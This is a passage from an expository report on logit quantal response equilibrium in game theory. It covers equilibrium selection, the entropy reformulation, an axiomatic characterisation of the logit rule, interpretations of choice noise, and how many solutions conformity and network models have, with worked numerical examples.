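When h is positive and smaller than J, the middle solution stays away from the ends as λ grows. At m = −h/J, the left-hand side is 0 and the right-hand side is negative. At a point slightly below −h/J, the left-hand side is a fixed negative number, while the right-hand side rises towards zero as λ grows and eventually exceeds it. The two sides must then be equal somewhere between these points, however close together they are, so the middle solution approaches −h/J.

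The friends' game has h = 0.25 and J = 0.75, so its mixed Nash equilibrium is m = −0.333. The middle solution is −0.469 at λ = 5, −0.388 at λ = 10, −0.338 at λ = 100 and −0.334 at λ = 1,000. The middle solution equals the mixed Nash equilibrium at every λ when h is 0, but otherwise they agree only in the limit as λ goes to infinity.

### Selecting one equilibrium

McKelvey and Palfrey also used λ to choose among Nash equilibria. At λ = 0 there is exactly one logit equilibrium, with every option equally likely. As λ gradually increases, this equilibrium moves along a path that ends at a single Nash equilibrium in generic games, which exclude those whose payoffs coincide in special ways. Yi calls the end of this path the logit solution, a name McKelvey and Palfrey later gave it, and warns against confusing it with the limits of logit equilibria in general, of which there may be many.

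For the friends, the probability of choosing the park starts at 0.5 when λ = 0 and falls to 0.402 at λ = 0.5, 0.196 at λ = 1 and 0.020 at λ = 2, so the path leads to the café. It can't turn back towards the park, because it would have to cross the gap between 0.5 and 2/3, where there is no logit equilibrium with a positive λ. A friend who expects the other to choose the park with a probability below 2/3 finds the café better and chooses the park less than half the time.

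This argument does not use the exponential function. In *Quantal Response Equilibrium with Symmetry*, Friedman and Mauersberger (2022) generalise the argument to games with two agents, two options each and two pure-strategy equilibria. Under certain conditions on the payoffs, uniform play connects to only one Nash equilibrium for a family of noise rules that are the same for all agents, depend only on payoff differences and do not depend on how the options are labelled.

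If the two meeting places gave the same payoff, the friends' game would no longer be generic. Uniform play would be a logit equilibrium at every λ, and at λ = 2 the path would fork, with new branches towards the park and the café. *On the smooth unfolding of bifurcations in quantal-response equilibria* (2023) analyses such forks, including some in games with a single Nash equilibrium, such as the prisoner's dilemma.

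Suppose that in a prisoner's dilemma, informing gives a payoff 0.1 higher than staying quiet if the other suspect informs, and 10.1 higher if the other stays quiet. Informing is always better, so the only Nash equilibrium has both suspects inform. At λ = 1, there are three logit equilibria. In one, each suspect stays quiet with probability 0.158. In the other two, one suspect stays quiet with probability 0.450 and the other with probability 0.010. The first suspect expects the other to inform, so staying quiet loses almost nothing, and he does it nearly half the time. The other expects this, has much more to gain by informing, and so almost always informs. At λ = 0.1 and at λ = 100, there is only one logit equilibrium.

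Yi's own application gives some reason to doubt that people reach the selected equilibrium. Yi studied games in which members of a group choose an effort level, each does best by matching a group statistic such as the minimum or the median, and everyone gains if the whole group works harder. In Yi's version, with a continuous range of efforts and a penalty that grows with the square of the mismatch, the only limit of logit equilibria is the highest effort. In experiments on a median game by Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, groups stayed at whatever median they had started with, usually a lower one. The comparison isn't exact, because their participants chose from a short list of effort levels, and Yi shows that this coarseness matters. Still, each group's starting point determined its outcome, and the path from uniform play doesn't take that starting point into account.

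### A Nash equilibrium of a different game

The noise in a logit equilibrium can be moved out of the agents' responses and into their payoffs. Osawa (2026), in *Sampling Logit Equilibrium and Endogenous Payoff Distortion*, uses a result of Hofbauer and Sandholm for large populations. Let xᵢ be the share of the population that chooses option i and πᵢ its expected payoff. The logit equilibria are exactly the Nash equilibria of a game in which option i pays

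πᵢ − (1/λ) log xᵢ

Since xᵢ is below 1, its logarithm is negative, so the extra term is a bonus. The bonus is large for options that few people choose and is zero for an option that everyone chooses.

The two sets of equilibria coincide. In a Nash equilibrium of the altered game, every option must be in use, since the bonus for an unused option would be infinite. All options must therefore have the same altered payoff c, so πᵢ − (1/λ) log xᵢ = c for every i. Solving for the share gives xᵢ = exp(λπᵢ) × exp(−λc). The second factor is the same for all options, and since the shares add up to one, it must equal 1 divided by the sum of the exp(λπⱼ). This gives the logit rule. The steps also work in reverse, so every logit equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the altered game.

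The same algebra applies to matching pennies if a population of Rows meets a population of Columns. With λ = 1, the bonus is −log x:

| Option | Share | Expected payoff | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0.894 | 2.82 | 0.11 | 2.93 |
| Down | 0.106 | 0.69 | 2.24 | 2.93 |
| Left | 0.313 | 0.11 | 1.16 | 1.27 |
| Right | 0.687 | 0.89 | 0.38 | 1.27 |

In the altered game nobody makes a mistake. The Column players who choose Left do as well as those who choose Right, as in any Nash equilibrium. Both descriptions give the same choice probabilities, so we cannot tell them apart using data on choices.

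A similar reformulation works for a single agent who picks a mix of options. The agent maximises the expected payoff plus 1/λ times the entropy of the mix, −Σ xᵢ log xᵢ, which measures how evenly the mix spreads probability. For Column at λ = 1, the logit mix earns 0.65 and has an entropy of 0.62, for a total of 1.27. Always playing Right earns 0.89 and has no entropy, so its total is 0.89. Friedman and Mauersberger trace this derivation to work by Stahl and by Weibull and colleagues, who treat precise choice as costly, and add that the entropy cost is somewhat arbitrary. *Generalized Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Shukla, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to players who maximise other smoothed versions of expected payoff, and proves that an equilibrium still exists under mild conditions.

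### Why the logit rule and not another

Regular rules are numerous, and so far the logit rule has had only convenience and the Gumbel distribution in its favour. Sandomirskiy and colleagues give a different argument, which doesn't start from a response rule at all. They consider solution concepts, meaning any method that assigns to every game at least one predicted set of choice distributions. Nash equilibrium is one such method, and logit equilibrium with a given λ is another. They then impose three conditions:

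- **Expectation-monotonicity:** if one option has a strictly higher expected payoff than another, given what the others actually do, the agent chooses it at least as often.
- **Bracketing:** if agents play two unrelated games at once and their payoffs add up, then playing each game separately, according to a prediction for that game, is among the predictions for the pair.
- **Anonymity:** renaming the agents only renames the predictions.

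The theorem is that any solution concept that meets all three conditions predicts either only Nash equilibria in every game or only logit equilibria with the same λ in every game.

The bracketing condition requires choice probabilities to be the same whether the modeller treats two choices as one decision or two, and logit is the only regular noise rule that satisfies it. Suppose an agent faces the same choice twice, between options worth 2 and 1. Luce's ratio rule gives the better option a probability of 2/3, so if the choices are modelled separately, the agent picks it both times with probability 4/9. If they are modelled as one decision, the four combinations are worth 4, 3, 3 and 2, and the ratio rule gives the best one a probability of 4/12, or 1/3. Probit fails the condition too. The logit rule gives the same answer either way, because exp(λ(a + b)) equals exp(λa) × exp(λb).

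The proof begins with a test game in which only one agent has a choice, between an option worth 1 and an option worth 0. Suppose the solution concept gives the worse option zero probability. Then no agent in any game can play an inferior option. If an agent did so in a game where it loses 0.1, we could combine eleven copies of that game with the test game. Switching to the better option in all eleven copies would gain 1.1, more than the 1 lost by switching to the worse option in the test game. But bracketing gives the combination with the higher total probability zero, because it includes the worse option in the test game, and gives the original combination positive probability. This violates expectation-monotonicity. So agents play only best responses, and every prediction is a Nash equilibrium.

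Now suppose that the worse option has some chance. Sandomirskiy and colleagues show that every option in every game then has a positive probability, and that options with equal expected payoffs are equally likely. Let o(x) be the odds of the better option, its probability divided by that of the worse one, in a test game where it is worth x and the other is worth 0. Combine the test games for x, y and x + y. An agent who takes the better option in the first two games and the worse one in the third earns x + y, and so does an agent who does the opposite. If the solution concept makes one prediction per game, these combinations must be equally likely, so dividing the probability of the first by that of the second must give 1:

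o(x) × o(y) / o(x + y) = 1

Rearranging shows that the odds of the better option at a payoff advantage of x + y are the product of its odds at x and at y, so the log odds add. The only functions that add in this way and never decrease are straight lines through zero, so the log odds are λx, which is the logit rule. One observed probability then determines λ and all the other probabilities. If the better option has a probability of 0.731 when its advantage is 1, then λ = 1 and its probability at an advantage of 2 must be 0.881.

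Anonymity matters least. Without it, agents may have different values of λ, and some may best-respond while others follow the logit rule. The theorem also implies that λ is the same across games, which is more of a problem because McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber rejected this in an experiment. A defender of bracketing can reply that the condition only requires a prediction in which people treat games separately to be available, not that people actually treat them separately. But as Sandomirskiy and colleagues acknowledge, bracketing excludes the otherwise attractive rule of discarding any Nash equilibrium that is worse for everyone than another one.

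Another substantive assumption is that players respond to expected payoffs. In the Nash equilibrium of matching pennies, both of Row's options have an expected payoff of 0.9, but Up yields 9 one time in ten and Down yields 1 nine times in ten. A cautious Row might well prefer Down. Sandomirskiy and colleagues therefore also study a weaker condition, which ranks one option above another only if it is at least as likely to beat every payoff threshold. Under this condition, agents respond to some summary of the payoff distribution that need not be the average. For example, the summary −log E[exp(−payoff)] gives Up a value of 0.11 and Down a value of 0.84. Nash and logit equilibrium are the special cases in which the summary is the expected payoff.

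Nash and logit equilibrium, the two concepts that survive the theorem, also differ in how players break ties. Best responders may break them however they like, even in ways that link unrelated games, but logit responders must give tied options equal probability. Suppose two people play two games of ordinary matching pennies at the same time, with every win worth 1. Each could toss one coin and use the result in both games. This is a Nash equilibrium, since neither can gain by doing something else. It is not a logit equilibrium, because each player's four combinations of choices have equal expected payoffs and so must each have probability 1/4.

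None of this independently shows that expectations are correct, because expectation-monotonicity compares options by their payoffs against what the others actually do, and so already assumes that agents anticipate one another well enough to pick the better option more often. Sandomirskiy and colleagues stress that this is weaker than perfect foresight, but it still excludes level-k models, in which each agent assumes that the others reason one step less than it does. Such an agent can be confidently wrong about the others and choose the worse option most of the time.

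## What the condition can be taken to mean

The consistency condition, σ = logit(λ × payoffs(σ)), does not specify why choices vary, whether a probability describes one person or a crowd, or how anyone comes to expect the right probabilities. Economists and physicists have answered these questions in several ways, which lead to the same choice probabilities but differ on whether agents make mistakes and how much they have to know.

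Matching pennies with a prize of 9 shows the differences. At λ = 1, Row plays Up with probability 0.894 and Column plays Left with probability 0.313. Column's expectation about Row is correct, and it implies that Left wins 11% of the time and Right 89%.

### Private payoff shocks

Column may have good reasons for playing Left. The logit rule can be derived by adding random shocks to each option's payoff that change from one occasion to the next. Suppose Column sees these shocks before choosing and Row does not. Without the shocks, Right is worth 0.787 more than Left, so Left is Column's best response only when the shocks raise its payoff relative to Right's by more than 0.787. This happens with probability 0.313, and Column plays Left on those occasions.

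Row knows how the shocks are distributed but not what they are today, so Row can only expect Left with probability 0.313. A Bayes-Nash equilibrium is a situation of this kind, in which every agent best-responds given their own private information and correctly anticipates how the others' choices depend on the others' private information. Goeree and colleagues observed in 2005 that any QRE derived from private payoff shocks is a Bayes-Nash equilibrium of the game with the shocks added.

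The idea goes back to John Harsanyi. In a mixed Nash equilibrium, the options an agent mixes have the same expected payoff, so the agent has no reason to stick to the equilibrium probabilities. In a seminar held during the 1994 Nobel prize week, recorded in *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994), Harsanyi says that this makes such equilibria potentially unstable. His remedy was to let payoffs fluctuate at random, so that each player almost always has a single best choice but looks random to everyone else. These fluctuations are vanishingly small, and behaviour stays at the Nash equilibrium, whereas the shocks in a QRE do not shrink to zero and move behaviour away from it.

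The shocks have to be hidden from the other players as well as from the modeller. Blume and Durlauf, in *Equilibrium Concepts for Social Interaction Models*, attribute random choice either to personal characteristics that the modeller does not observe or to some form of bounded rationality. But the other players may know about a characteristic that the modeller does not observe. If Row knows that this Column is fond of Left, Row will expect Left with a probability well above 0.313, and the condition no longer describes Row's expectations.

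Expectations that are right about probabilities can still be wrong about the choice that someone actually makes. Blume and Durlauf also study agents who respond to the others' actual choices. They call the result a Gibbs equilibrium: a joint distribution of everyone's choices in which each agent's choice follows the logit rule given what the others have chosen. For the two friends at λ = 2, the two concepts give quite different results:

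| | Both at the café | Both in the park | They miss each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Logit equilibrium** | 96% | 0.04% | 4% |
| **Gibbs equilibrium** | 85% | 12% | 3% |

Friends who see each other's choices can get stuck together in the park, because each usually goes there after seeing the other there. Friends who only have an expectation of each other's choices almost never both end up there. A Gibbs equilibrium may also fail to exist. In Blume and Durlauf's example, three people in a line each want to match the average of their neighbours. No joint distribution fits their responses to one another's actual choices, although the consistency condition has a solution.

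### Mistakes that everyone allows for

Column may instead play Left by mistake. McKelvey and Palfrey's players choose noisily and assume that the others do too. Goeree and colleagues find this realistic in their 2018 primer, and note that people in athletics, business and politics seem to adjust their behaviour because they expect themselves and others to make mistakes.

The 0.313 is the same whether Column errs or has private reasons, but the two readings disagree about whether Column would gain by always playing Right, assuming Row did not react. If Left was a mistake, Column's average payoff would rise from 0.65 to 0.89. Always playing Right would hurt Column if there were private reasons for Left, because it would ignore them. With Gumbel shocks, the average total payoff from taking the better option each time is a constant plus the expected payoff plus 1/λ times the entropy of the mix.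 Without the constant, this total is 1.27 for Column. Always playing Right gives 0.89 plus the same constant, so Column would lose 0.38. Anyone who wants to use a fitted logit equilibrium to judge whether people need help with their decisions has to establish first which reading is right, and choices in a single game cannot establish that.

Treating the noise as mistakes also allows a wider range of behaviour than treating it as additive payoff shocks. With additive shocks, raising the payoff of one option can never make another option more likely. Goeree and colleagues construct a regular noise rule for three options in which it can. The probability of option 1 is proportional to exp(π₁)/(1 + π₂² + π₃²), and the other two follow the same pattern. With payoffs of 1, 0 and −1, option 1 has a probability of 0.724, which increases to 0.744 when the third payoff rises to −0.5. No distribution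 of additive private shocks can produce that increase, yet the rule still favours better options and has an equilibrium in every finite game. A simpler example is Luce's ratio rule, under which choices can change when every payoff rises by the same amount, which is impossible with additive shocks.

Such rules matter in practice when the stakes vary. Goeree and colleagues point out that an error of 25 cents is unlikely in a decision about pennies but common in one about hundreds of dollars. If shocks are additive and fixed in size, choices should become much less variable as the stakes rise. But when Laury and Holt raised payoffs in an experiment from several dollars to several hundred, choices did not become less variable. Shocks that multiply payoffs fit this result better and lead to a version of Luce's ratio rule with the payoffs raised to a power.

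### Shares of a population

A probability can also be read as the share of a population that chooses an option. Nash called this the mass-action interpretation in his doctoral thesis, *Non-Cooperative Games* (1950). Each role in the game has its own population, and members meet at random. They need not know the structure of the game or be able to reason about it. They only learn from experience how well each option does. If the shares are stable, and people use only the options that experience shows to be best, the shares form a Nash equilibrium.

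If people learn the average payoff of each option as before but respond to it by the logit rule, the stable shares are a logit equilibrium and must satisfy σ = logit(λ × payoffs(σ)). About 31% of the Column population plays Left, and these could be the same people every day or different people each time. In their primer, Goeree and colleagues describe equilibrium as a state with no opportunity for learning, because beliefs already match the choice probabilities.

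Nash's participants learn payoffs rather than how other people behave. A member of the Row population who has found that Up earns 2.82 on average and Down 0.69 has all the information the logit rule requires, and may have no opinion about how often Column plays Left. A population can therefore satisfy the equation even if its members would predict the other side's play poorly. The condition in this report is strictly about expectations, so such a population behaves as if it met the condition.

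Noise makes this kind of learning easier. A participant learns an option's payoff by trying it or by watching someone who does. In a Nash equilibrium some options may go unused, and people who only copy one another can settle on a state that is not an equilibrium, as Jörgen Weibull showed at the Nobel seminar. Under the logit rule every option has some users.

Nash expected only "some sort of approximate equilibrium", because people's information, their use of it and the stability of the frequencies would all be imperfect. Logit equilibrium allows for imperfect use of information but assumes that the information is perfect and the frequencies stable.

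### The likeliest average

Leonidov's large-population derivation takes the view of an outside observer. Given a common expectation mᵉ, the observer asks which mean choice is most likely to occur. The answer depends on two things. With N agents, any particular list of who chooses what has a probability proportional to exp(Nλ(h + Jmᵉ)m), where m is the mean of the list. This favours lists in which nearly everyone follows the pull of preference and conformity. But there are far more lists with a mean near zero than with a mean near one, and their number grows roughly as exp(N × H(m)), where H(m) is the entropy of the two shares. The likeliest mean maximises

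λ(h + Jmᵉ)m + H(m)

and setting the slope to zero gives λ(h + Jmᵉ) = artanh(m), or m = tanh(λ(h + Jmᵉ)).

If 100 commuters with h = 0, J = 1 and λ = 1.5 all expect a mean choice of 0.5, each cycles with probability 0.82. The most likely list of individual choices has all 100 cycling, but its probability is about 1 in 560 million. Each list with 82 cyclists is much less likely still, but there are about 3 × 10¹⁹ such lists, with a combined probability of 10%. The most likely number of cyclists is therefore 82. Leonidov defines equilibrium as the most likely list but then solves for the most likely mean, and only the latter gives the logit result.

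This interpretation assumes nothing new about the agents, since the observer calculates the likelihood. It does not explain why expectations would be correct, which Leonidov has to assume separately. It also does not help to choose between solutions, because with these values the condition holds at −0.859, 0 and 0.859, and each is the most likely mean if everyone expects it.

### A forecast that stays true when people believe it

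Suppose the local radio station announces every morning what share of the town will cycle, and everyone believes it. If the station announces 75%, then 82% cycle, and the forecast is wrong because people believed it. Weather forecasts don't have this problem, because believing them doesn't change the weather. If the station announces 93%, then 93% cycle, and the forecast is correct. A correct forecast is a solution of the consistency condition, so the proof that a logit equilibrium exists also proves that at least one correct forecast exists.

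Economists saw the difficulty before Nash. Streb (2015), in *Nash's interpretations of equilibrium*, quotes Leonid Hurwicz, who wrote in 1945 that a person's rational behaviour is determinate if the behaviour of others is known in advance, but that theirs cannot be known if they are also to behave rationally. Hurwicz called this a logical impasse.

Nash's thesis offers a second interpretation of equilibrium, for a game that people play only once. Nash looks for a "rational" prediction of what rational players will do. The prediction should be unique, the players should be able to deduce and use it, and knowing it should not lead any of them to act against it. A prediction that meets these requirements is an equilibrium. The players must know the full structure of the game, and Nash called the interpretation "quite strongly a rationalistic and idealizing" one.

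Nash's theory forecasts Up with probability 0.5 and Left with probability 0.1 in the matching pennies game, but logit responders who believed this forecast would not play that way. A Column player with λ = 1 would expect the same payoff from Left and Right, and so would play Left half the time. Best responders would also be indifferent between their options, so they would have no reason either to follow the forecast or to deviate from it. If the forecast is instead 0.894 for Up and 0.313 for Left, logit responders with λ = 1 who believe it will play with those probabilities.

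Uniqueness is harder to satisfy. In the town, forecasts of 50% and 7% also come true if people believe them, so a commuter who knows the whole model still cannot deduce which one to expect. For this reason, Eric van Damme, another speaker at the Nobel seminar, describes multiple equilibria as a problem for Nash's argument. The mass-action interpretation doesn't have this problem, because a population's history can determine which shares become stable.

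Economists know the idea best from Muth's *Rational Expectations and the Theory of Price Movements* (1961), which proposes that people's expectations are essentially the same as the predictions of the relevant economic theory. Streb credits the idea to Nash, who had already written of "rational expectations" in a 1950 paper on bargaining. But Nash's players deduce the prediction, while Muth described how firms' expectations turn out, whatever reasoning produces them.

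Muth applied the idea to the price in a single market. Suppose farmers decide how much to grow before they know the price. Each grows an amount equal to the price they expect, and the price is 10 minus the average amount grown. If they all expect 6, they grow 6 and the price is 4. The price matches their shared expectation only if they all expect 5.

Curtin recounts in *Inflation Expectations* that Muth began from survey data in which people's forecasts differed considerably, so the hypothesis does not require every individual to be right. If half the farmers expect a price of 4 and half expect 6, the average amount they produce is 5 and the price is 5, just as if everyone had been right, because each farmer's output changes in proportion to the expected price. A logit response is curved, so expectations that are right on average are not enough, as with the commuters who were split between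 expecting 0.92 and 0.08.

### Whether agents need to know λ

An agent who has to deduce the equilibrium needs to know the others' λ. Aumann and Brandenburger show that in a two-player game, if the players know each other's payoffs, rationality and expectations, those expectations form a Nash equilibrium. A similar argument works for logit responses. Suppose Row knows Column's payoffs and λ, knows that Column follows the logit rule, and knows that Column expects Up with probability q. Row can then calculate the probability that Column plays Left, and must expect Left with that probability. Column can do the same for Row. These two calculations are the two equations of the logit equilibrium.

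A player who is wrong about λ will have wrong expectations. Suppose both players have λ = 1, but Row thinks that Column has λ = 5 and calculates the equilibrium accordingly. Row expects Left with probability 0.167 and plays Up with probability 0.661. If Column correctly anticipates this, it plays Left with probability 0.420, two and a half times what Row expects.

An agent who learns from experience does not need λ, so only the researcher estimates it. A Row player who has often seen Column populations play Left 31% of the time can use that figure without knowing whether Column players are careless, have private reasons or follow the logit rule.

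Expectations can also be correct when Row and Column have different values of λ. If λ varies within the Column population, Row needs to expect the average share. Models that allow for this variation have to calculate that average, because the average of several logit responses is generally not itself a logit response.

### Accurate expectations and inaccurate choices

If choices are noisy because players make mistakes, it seems odd to assume that they can also deduce the logit equilibrium, which takes a computer in most games. A Column who has deduced it knows that Right is worth 0.89 and Left 0.11, yet picks Left 31% of the time. It is hard to see why someone who can solve the equations would fail to pick the larger of two numbers. The private-shock interpretation avoids this objection because Column makes no mistakes, but it assumes that Column can solve the equations and knows how Row's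 shocks are distributed.

The best reply is that people can learn frequencies without learning to choose perfectly. A commuter who passes a cycle counter every morning will know that 93% of the town cycles, and may still drive out of habit. A Row who has watched 100 Columns will usually estimate the probability of Left to within about 0.05. An error of that size leaves Row's probability of playing Up between 0.84 and 0.93, so behaviour can be close to the equilibrium even when expectations are not exact.

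This reply works only where people face the same situation repeatedly, others' behaviour is fairly stable, and people actually learn. It does not help with a game that strangers play once. According to *Hayek and Rational Expectations* (2017), a post on the economics blog Uneasy Money, the economist Friedrich Hayek conceded that theory does not explain how correct expectations come about, and only pointed to an observed tendency of markets to move towards equilibrium.

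A Column player who has seen Row play Up 89 times in 100 knows enough to stop playing Left. If Column keeps playing Left, ignorance cannot be the cause, and the noise must come from something that experience doesn't remove, such as lapses of attention or private reasons. Correct expectations and noisy choice are therefore most plausible together when people have had a lot of experience and their payoffs vary in ways that others can't see.

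When people have little experience of a game, some of the apparent noise in their choices may come from their expectations. In their 2005 paper, Goeree and colleagues mention that people with different experiences may hold different beliefs, which would make their choices vary even if each person optimised perfectly. Suppose every Column remembers only the last game and best-responds to it, while Row keeps playing Up with probability 0.894. Column then plays Left 11% of the time, after games in which Row played Down. A researcher who assumed that expectations were correct would explain this as a logit response with λ of about 2.7, although Column's choices contain no noise and vary only because Column is always certain that Row will repeat the last move.

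## How many consistent expectations exist, and whether behaviour reaches them

Brouwer's theorem guarantees that the consistency condition has at least one solution. It doesn't determine how many there are, or whether people who start with a wrong expectation ever reach a right one. For the conformity model, m = tanh(λ(h + Jm)), we can largely answer both questions with a single graph.

### Counting solutions on a graph

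Let h = 0, so commuters prefer cycling or driving only because others do it. As in the graph for the friends' game, the solutions are the points where the response curve, here tanh(λJm), meets the diagonal. The curve passes through the origin with slope λJ and flattens on both sides.

If λJ is 1 or less, the curve leaves the origin no more steeply than the diagonal and then flattens, so it stays below the diagonal for every positive m and above it for every negative m. The only solution is m = 0, where half the town cycles. If λJ is greater than 1, the curve is above the diagonal for small positive m. It is below the diagonal at m = 1, because tanh never reaches 1, so it must cross in between. It crosses only once, since the ratio tanh(λJm)/m falls steadily as m grows. The negative side is a mirror image, so there are three solutions, including m = 0.

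| λJ | Solutions | Share who cycle at the positive solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or less | 0 | – |
| 1.01 | 0, ±0.17 | 59% |
| 1.1 | 0, ±0.50 | 75% |
| 1.5 | 0, ±0.859 | 93% |
| 2 | 0, ±0.958 | 98% |

The outer solutions move away from zero quickly as λJ rises above 1. At λJ = 1 a town can only be evenly split, but at λJ = 1.1 it can also have three quarters or one quarter of its people on bicycles.

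The threshold depends on how strong conformity is relative to noise. A Gumbel shock has a standard deviation of about 1.28/λ, so λJ exceeds 1 when J is more than 0.78 standard deviations. Leonidov and colleagues (2021) show that the threshold isn't specific to the logit rule. For any noise distribution of the kind they study, it depends on the probability that the shocks to the two options are almost equal, because only people whose shocks are almost equal change their minds when the crowd shifts slightly. For normally distributed shocks, J has to exceed 0.89 standard deviations.

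### Private preference, congestion and mixed tastes

A positive h shifts the whole curve to the left by h/J. The upper crossing moves up a little. The lower and middle crossings move towards each other, meet, and vanish. They meet when the curve just touches the diagonal, where its slope λJ(1 − m²) is 1. This gives m² = 1 − 1/(λJ), and putting that m back into the consistency condition gives the formula of Leonidov and colleagues for h*, the private preference at which the two extra solutions disappear:

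h*/J = r − artanh(r)/(λJ), where r = √(1 − 1/(λJ))

For J = 1 and λ = 1.5, r is 0.577 and h* is 0.138. With h = 0.1, below h*, there are three solutions: −0.753, −0.324 and 0.907. With h = 0.2, above h*, there is only one, at 0.936. The ratio h*/J rises with precision, from 0.27 at λJ = 2 to 0.61 at λJ = 5, but never reaches 1. When h is at least J, cycling is at least as good as driving even for someone who expects everyone else to drive, so no level of precision can sustain a town where most people drive.

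The friends' game has h/J = 1/3, so the formula gives a threshold of λ ≈ 3.11. This is why the game had one logit equilibrium at λ = 2 and three at λ = 5.

If J is negative, commuters want to avoid the crowd. The curve then slopes downwards and can cross the diagonal only once, so a large population of identical agents has one solution at every λ, assuming everyone has the same mean choice. Two commuters who want to avoid each other can have different mean choices. With J = −1, h = 0 and λ = 1.5, they satisfy the condition if both choose evenly, but also if one has a mean choice of 0.859 and the other −0.859, or the reverse.

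Differences in taste can add solutions as well. Blume and Durlauf study a population in which half the people have h = 1 and half have h = −1. The condition becomes

m = ½ tanh(λ(1 + Jm)) + ½ tanh(λ(−1 + Jm))

With J = 1.5 and λ = 5, the fixed-point condition has five solutions: 0, ±0.735 and ±0.993. At 0, people follow their own tastes. At ±0.993, nearly everyone makes the same choice, including those whose own tastes favour the other one. According to Blume and Durlauf, the condition can have anywhere from 1 to 2n + 1 solutions when the population has n different values of h.

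### Networks

Blume and Durlauf put five agents on a line with h = 0 and J = 1, and each responds to the average expected choice of their one or two neighbours. If all five have the same mean choice m, every neighbourhood average is also m, and the fixed-point condition is m = tanh(λm), whose threshold is λ = 1.

Above λ = √2, or about 1.41, there are also solutions in which the two ends of the line disagree. Suppose agent 3, in the middle, has a mean choice of 0, and agents 4 and 5 mirror agents 2 and 1, so that m₄ = −m₂ and m₅ = −m₁. Agent 3's neighbours cancel out, which is consistent with 0. Agent 2's neighbours average m₁/2 and agent 1 has only agent 2 to follow, so m₂ = tanh(λm₁/2) and m₁ = tanh(λm₂). Combining the two gives

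m₁ = tanh(λ tanh(λm₁/2))

The right-hand side has slope λ²/2 at zero. As before, nonzero solutions appear when this slope exceeds 1, that is, when λ > √2. At λ = 2√2 the five mean choices are −0.987, −0.884, 0, 0.884 and 0.987, so one end of the line almost always drives and the other almost always cycles.

Blume and Durlauf say that a circle allows only symmetric solutions, which is true for some small circles but not for larger ones. In a circle of eight agents, two opposite agents can have a mean choice of 0 while the three agents on one side mirror the three on the other, with the signs reversed. The equations are then the same as for the line, and a divided solution appears at the same λ.

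The influences on the network reproduce some small patterns of mean choices in the same proportions, multiplied by a factor called an eigenvalue. If h = 0, a solution with such a pattern branches off from zero when λ times its eigenvalue passes 1. On the line, the eigenvalue is 1 for the pattern in which all five agents lean the same way and 0.71 for the pattern in which the ends lean in opposite directions, so the thresholds for λ are 1 and 1.41.

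For random networks, Leonidov, Savvateev and Semenov (2019), in *Quantal Response Equilibria in Binary Choice Games on Graphs*, derive the threshold

λJ = ⟨k⟩ / ⟨k²⟩

where ⟨k⟩ is the average number of links and ⟨k²⟩ the average of its square. Influences again add up over neighbours, which gives better-connected agents extra weight. If everyone has two links, the threshold is 2/4 = 0.5. If half the agents have one link and half have three, the average is still two but the threshold falls to 2/5 = 0.4. Their 2021 paper prints the ratio the other way up. The slope of the condition at zero, λJ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩, shows that the 2019 version is right.

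### A guarantee for any number of options

Wang (2026), in *Sharp Spectral Thresholds for Logit Fixed Points*, gives a condition that rules out multiple solutions without solving anything. It applies when payoffs change in proportion to the shares choosing each option. Write the payoffs as Wx + b, where x is the list of shares, b is a list of fixed payoffs, and W is a table of how much each option's payoff rises with each share. Measure a change in shares or payoffs by the square root of its sum of squares. The norm of W is the largest factor by which it can magnify a change in shares into a change in payoffs, leaving out any part of the payoff change that is common to all options, since logit choices ignore it. Wang's theorem says that if

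λ × norm of W < 2

then there is exactly one solution, and repeated substitution converges to it from any starting point.

The proof compares two different expectations before and after one round of substitution. Applying W to them gives payoffs that differ by at most the norm times the distance between the expectations. The logit rule then gives choice probabilities that differ by at most λ/2 times the payoff difference. The difference comes closest to this bound when two options have probability one half each and the rest have almost none, because choices are most sensitive there. If λ/2 times the norm is below 1, every round brings the two expectations closer together. Substitution leaves solutions unchanged, so two different solutions could not get closer, and there can be at most one. Older proofs used λ instead of λ/2 for the logit step, so they ruled out a second solution only when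 λ times the norm was below 1, rather than below 2.

Wang's threshold of 2 and the conformity model's λJ = 1 are the same boundary with payoffs coded differently. In the conformity model, moving 1% of the town from driving to cycling raises m by 0.02. Cycling then gains 0.02J and driving loses 0.02J, so payoffs change by 2J times the change in shares. The norm is therefore 2J, and 2λJ < 2 is the same as λJ < 1. In Wang's own example, each of two options pays minus the share choosing the other. The payoff difference is m, compared with 2Jm in the conformity model, so J is 1/2 and the condition is m = tanh(λm/2). It has one solution up to λ = 2 and three above it. Models with many options often have option l pay J times its own share pₗ, which also puts the boundary for two options at λJ = 2. A value of λJ in one paper can therefore represent twice as much conformity as the same value in another.

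The condition is sufficient for a single equilibrium but often not necessary. If cycling, driving and the bus each have a payoff of J times the share of travellers who choose them, Wang's condition guarantees a single equilibrium only for λJ below 2, but a second one first appears at about 2.75. Wang extends the guarantee to several populations, so it also applies to matching pennies. With a prize of 9, the norm is 5 and the guarantee covers only λ below 0.4, although the game has a single logit equilibrium at every λ. The condition is most conservative in games like this one, where one side's response pushes against the other's, because the norm measures the strength of the feedback but not its direction.

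Wang's second theorem applies when W is symmetric, meaning that each option's share affects another option's payoff as much as the reverse. It takes the direction of feedback into account, so only feedback that reinforces itself counts towards the limit of 2. A large population with negative J therefore has one solution at any λ, as the graph showed. The theorem doesn't guarantee that repeated substitution converges, though. With J = −1, h = 0 and λ = 1.5, an expected mean choice of 0.5 leads to −0.635, then 0.741, then −0.805, and the sequence eventually alternates between 0.859 and −0.859. Traffic in a town could alternate in the same way if everybody responded each morning to the previous day's traffic.

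### Which solutions a population reaches

People rarely all reconsider their choices at the same time. In Blume and Durlauf's model, each agent revises its choice at its own random moments, on average once per unit of time. The agent looks at what the others are doing and chooses again by the logit rule, in effect expecting them to keep their current choices. Two agents almost never revise at the same moment.

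During a short time dt, a fraction dt of a large population revises. These people had a mean choice of about m and now have one of tanh(λ(h + Jm)), so the average follows

dm/dt = tanh(λ(h + Jm)) − m

Blume and Durlauf show that over any fixed stretch of time, the actual average stays as close to this path as one likes if the population is large enough. The average stands still exactly where the consistency condition holds. It rises where the curve is above the diagonal and falls where the curve is below it.

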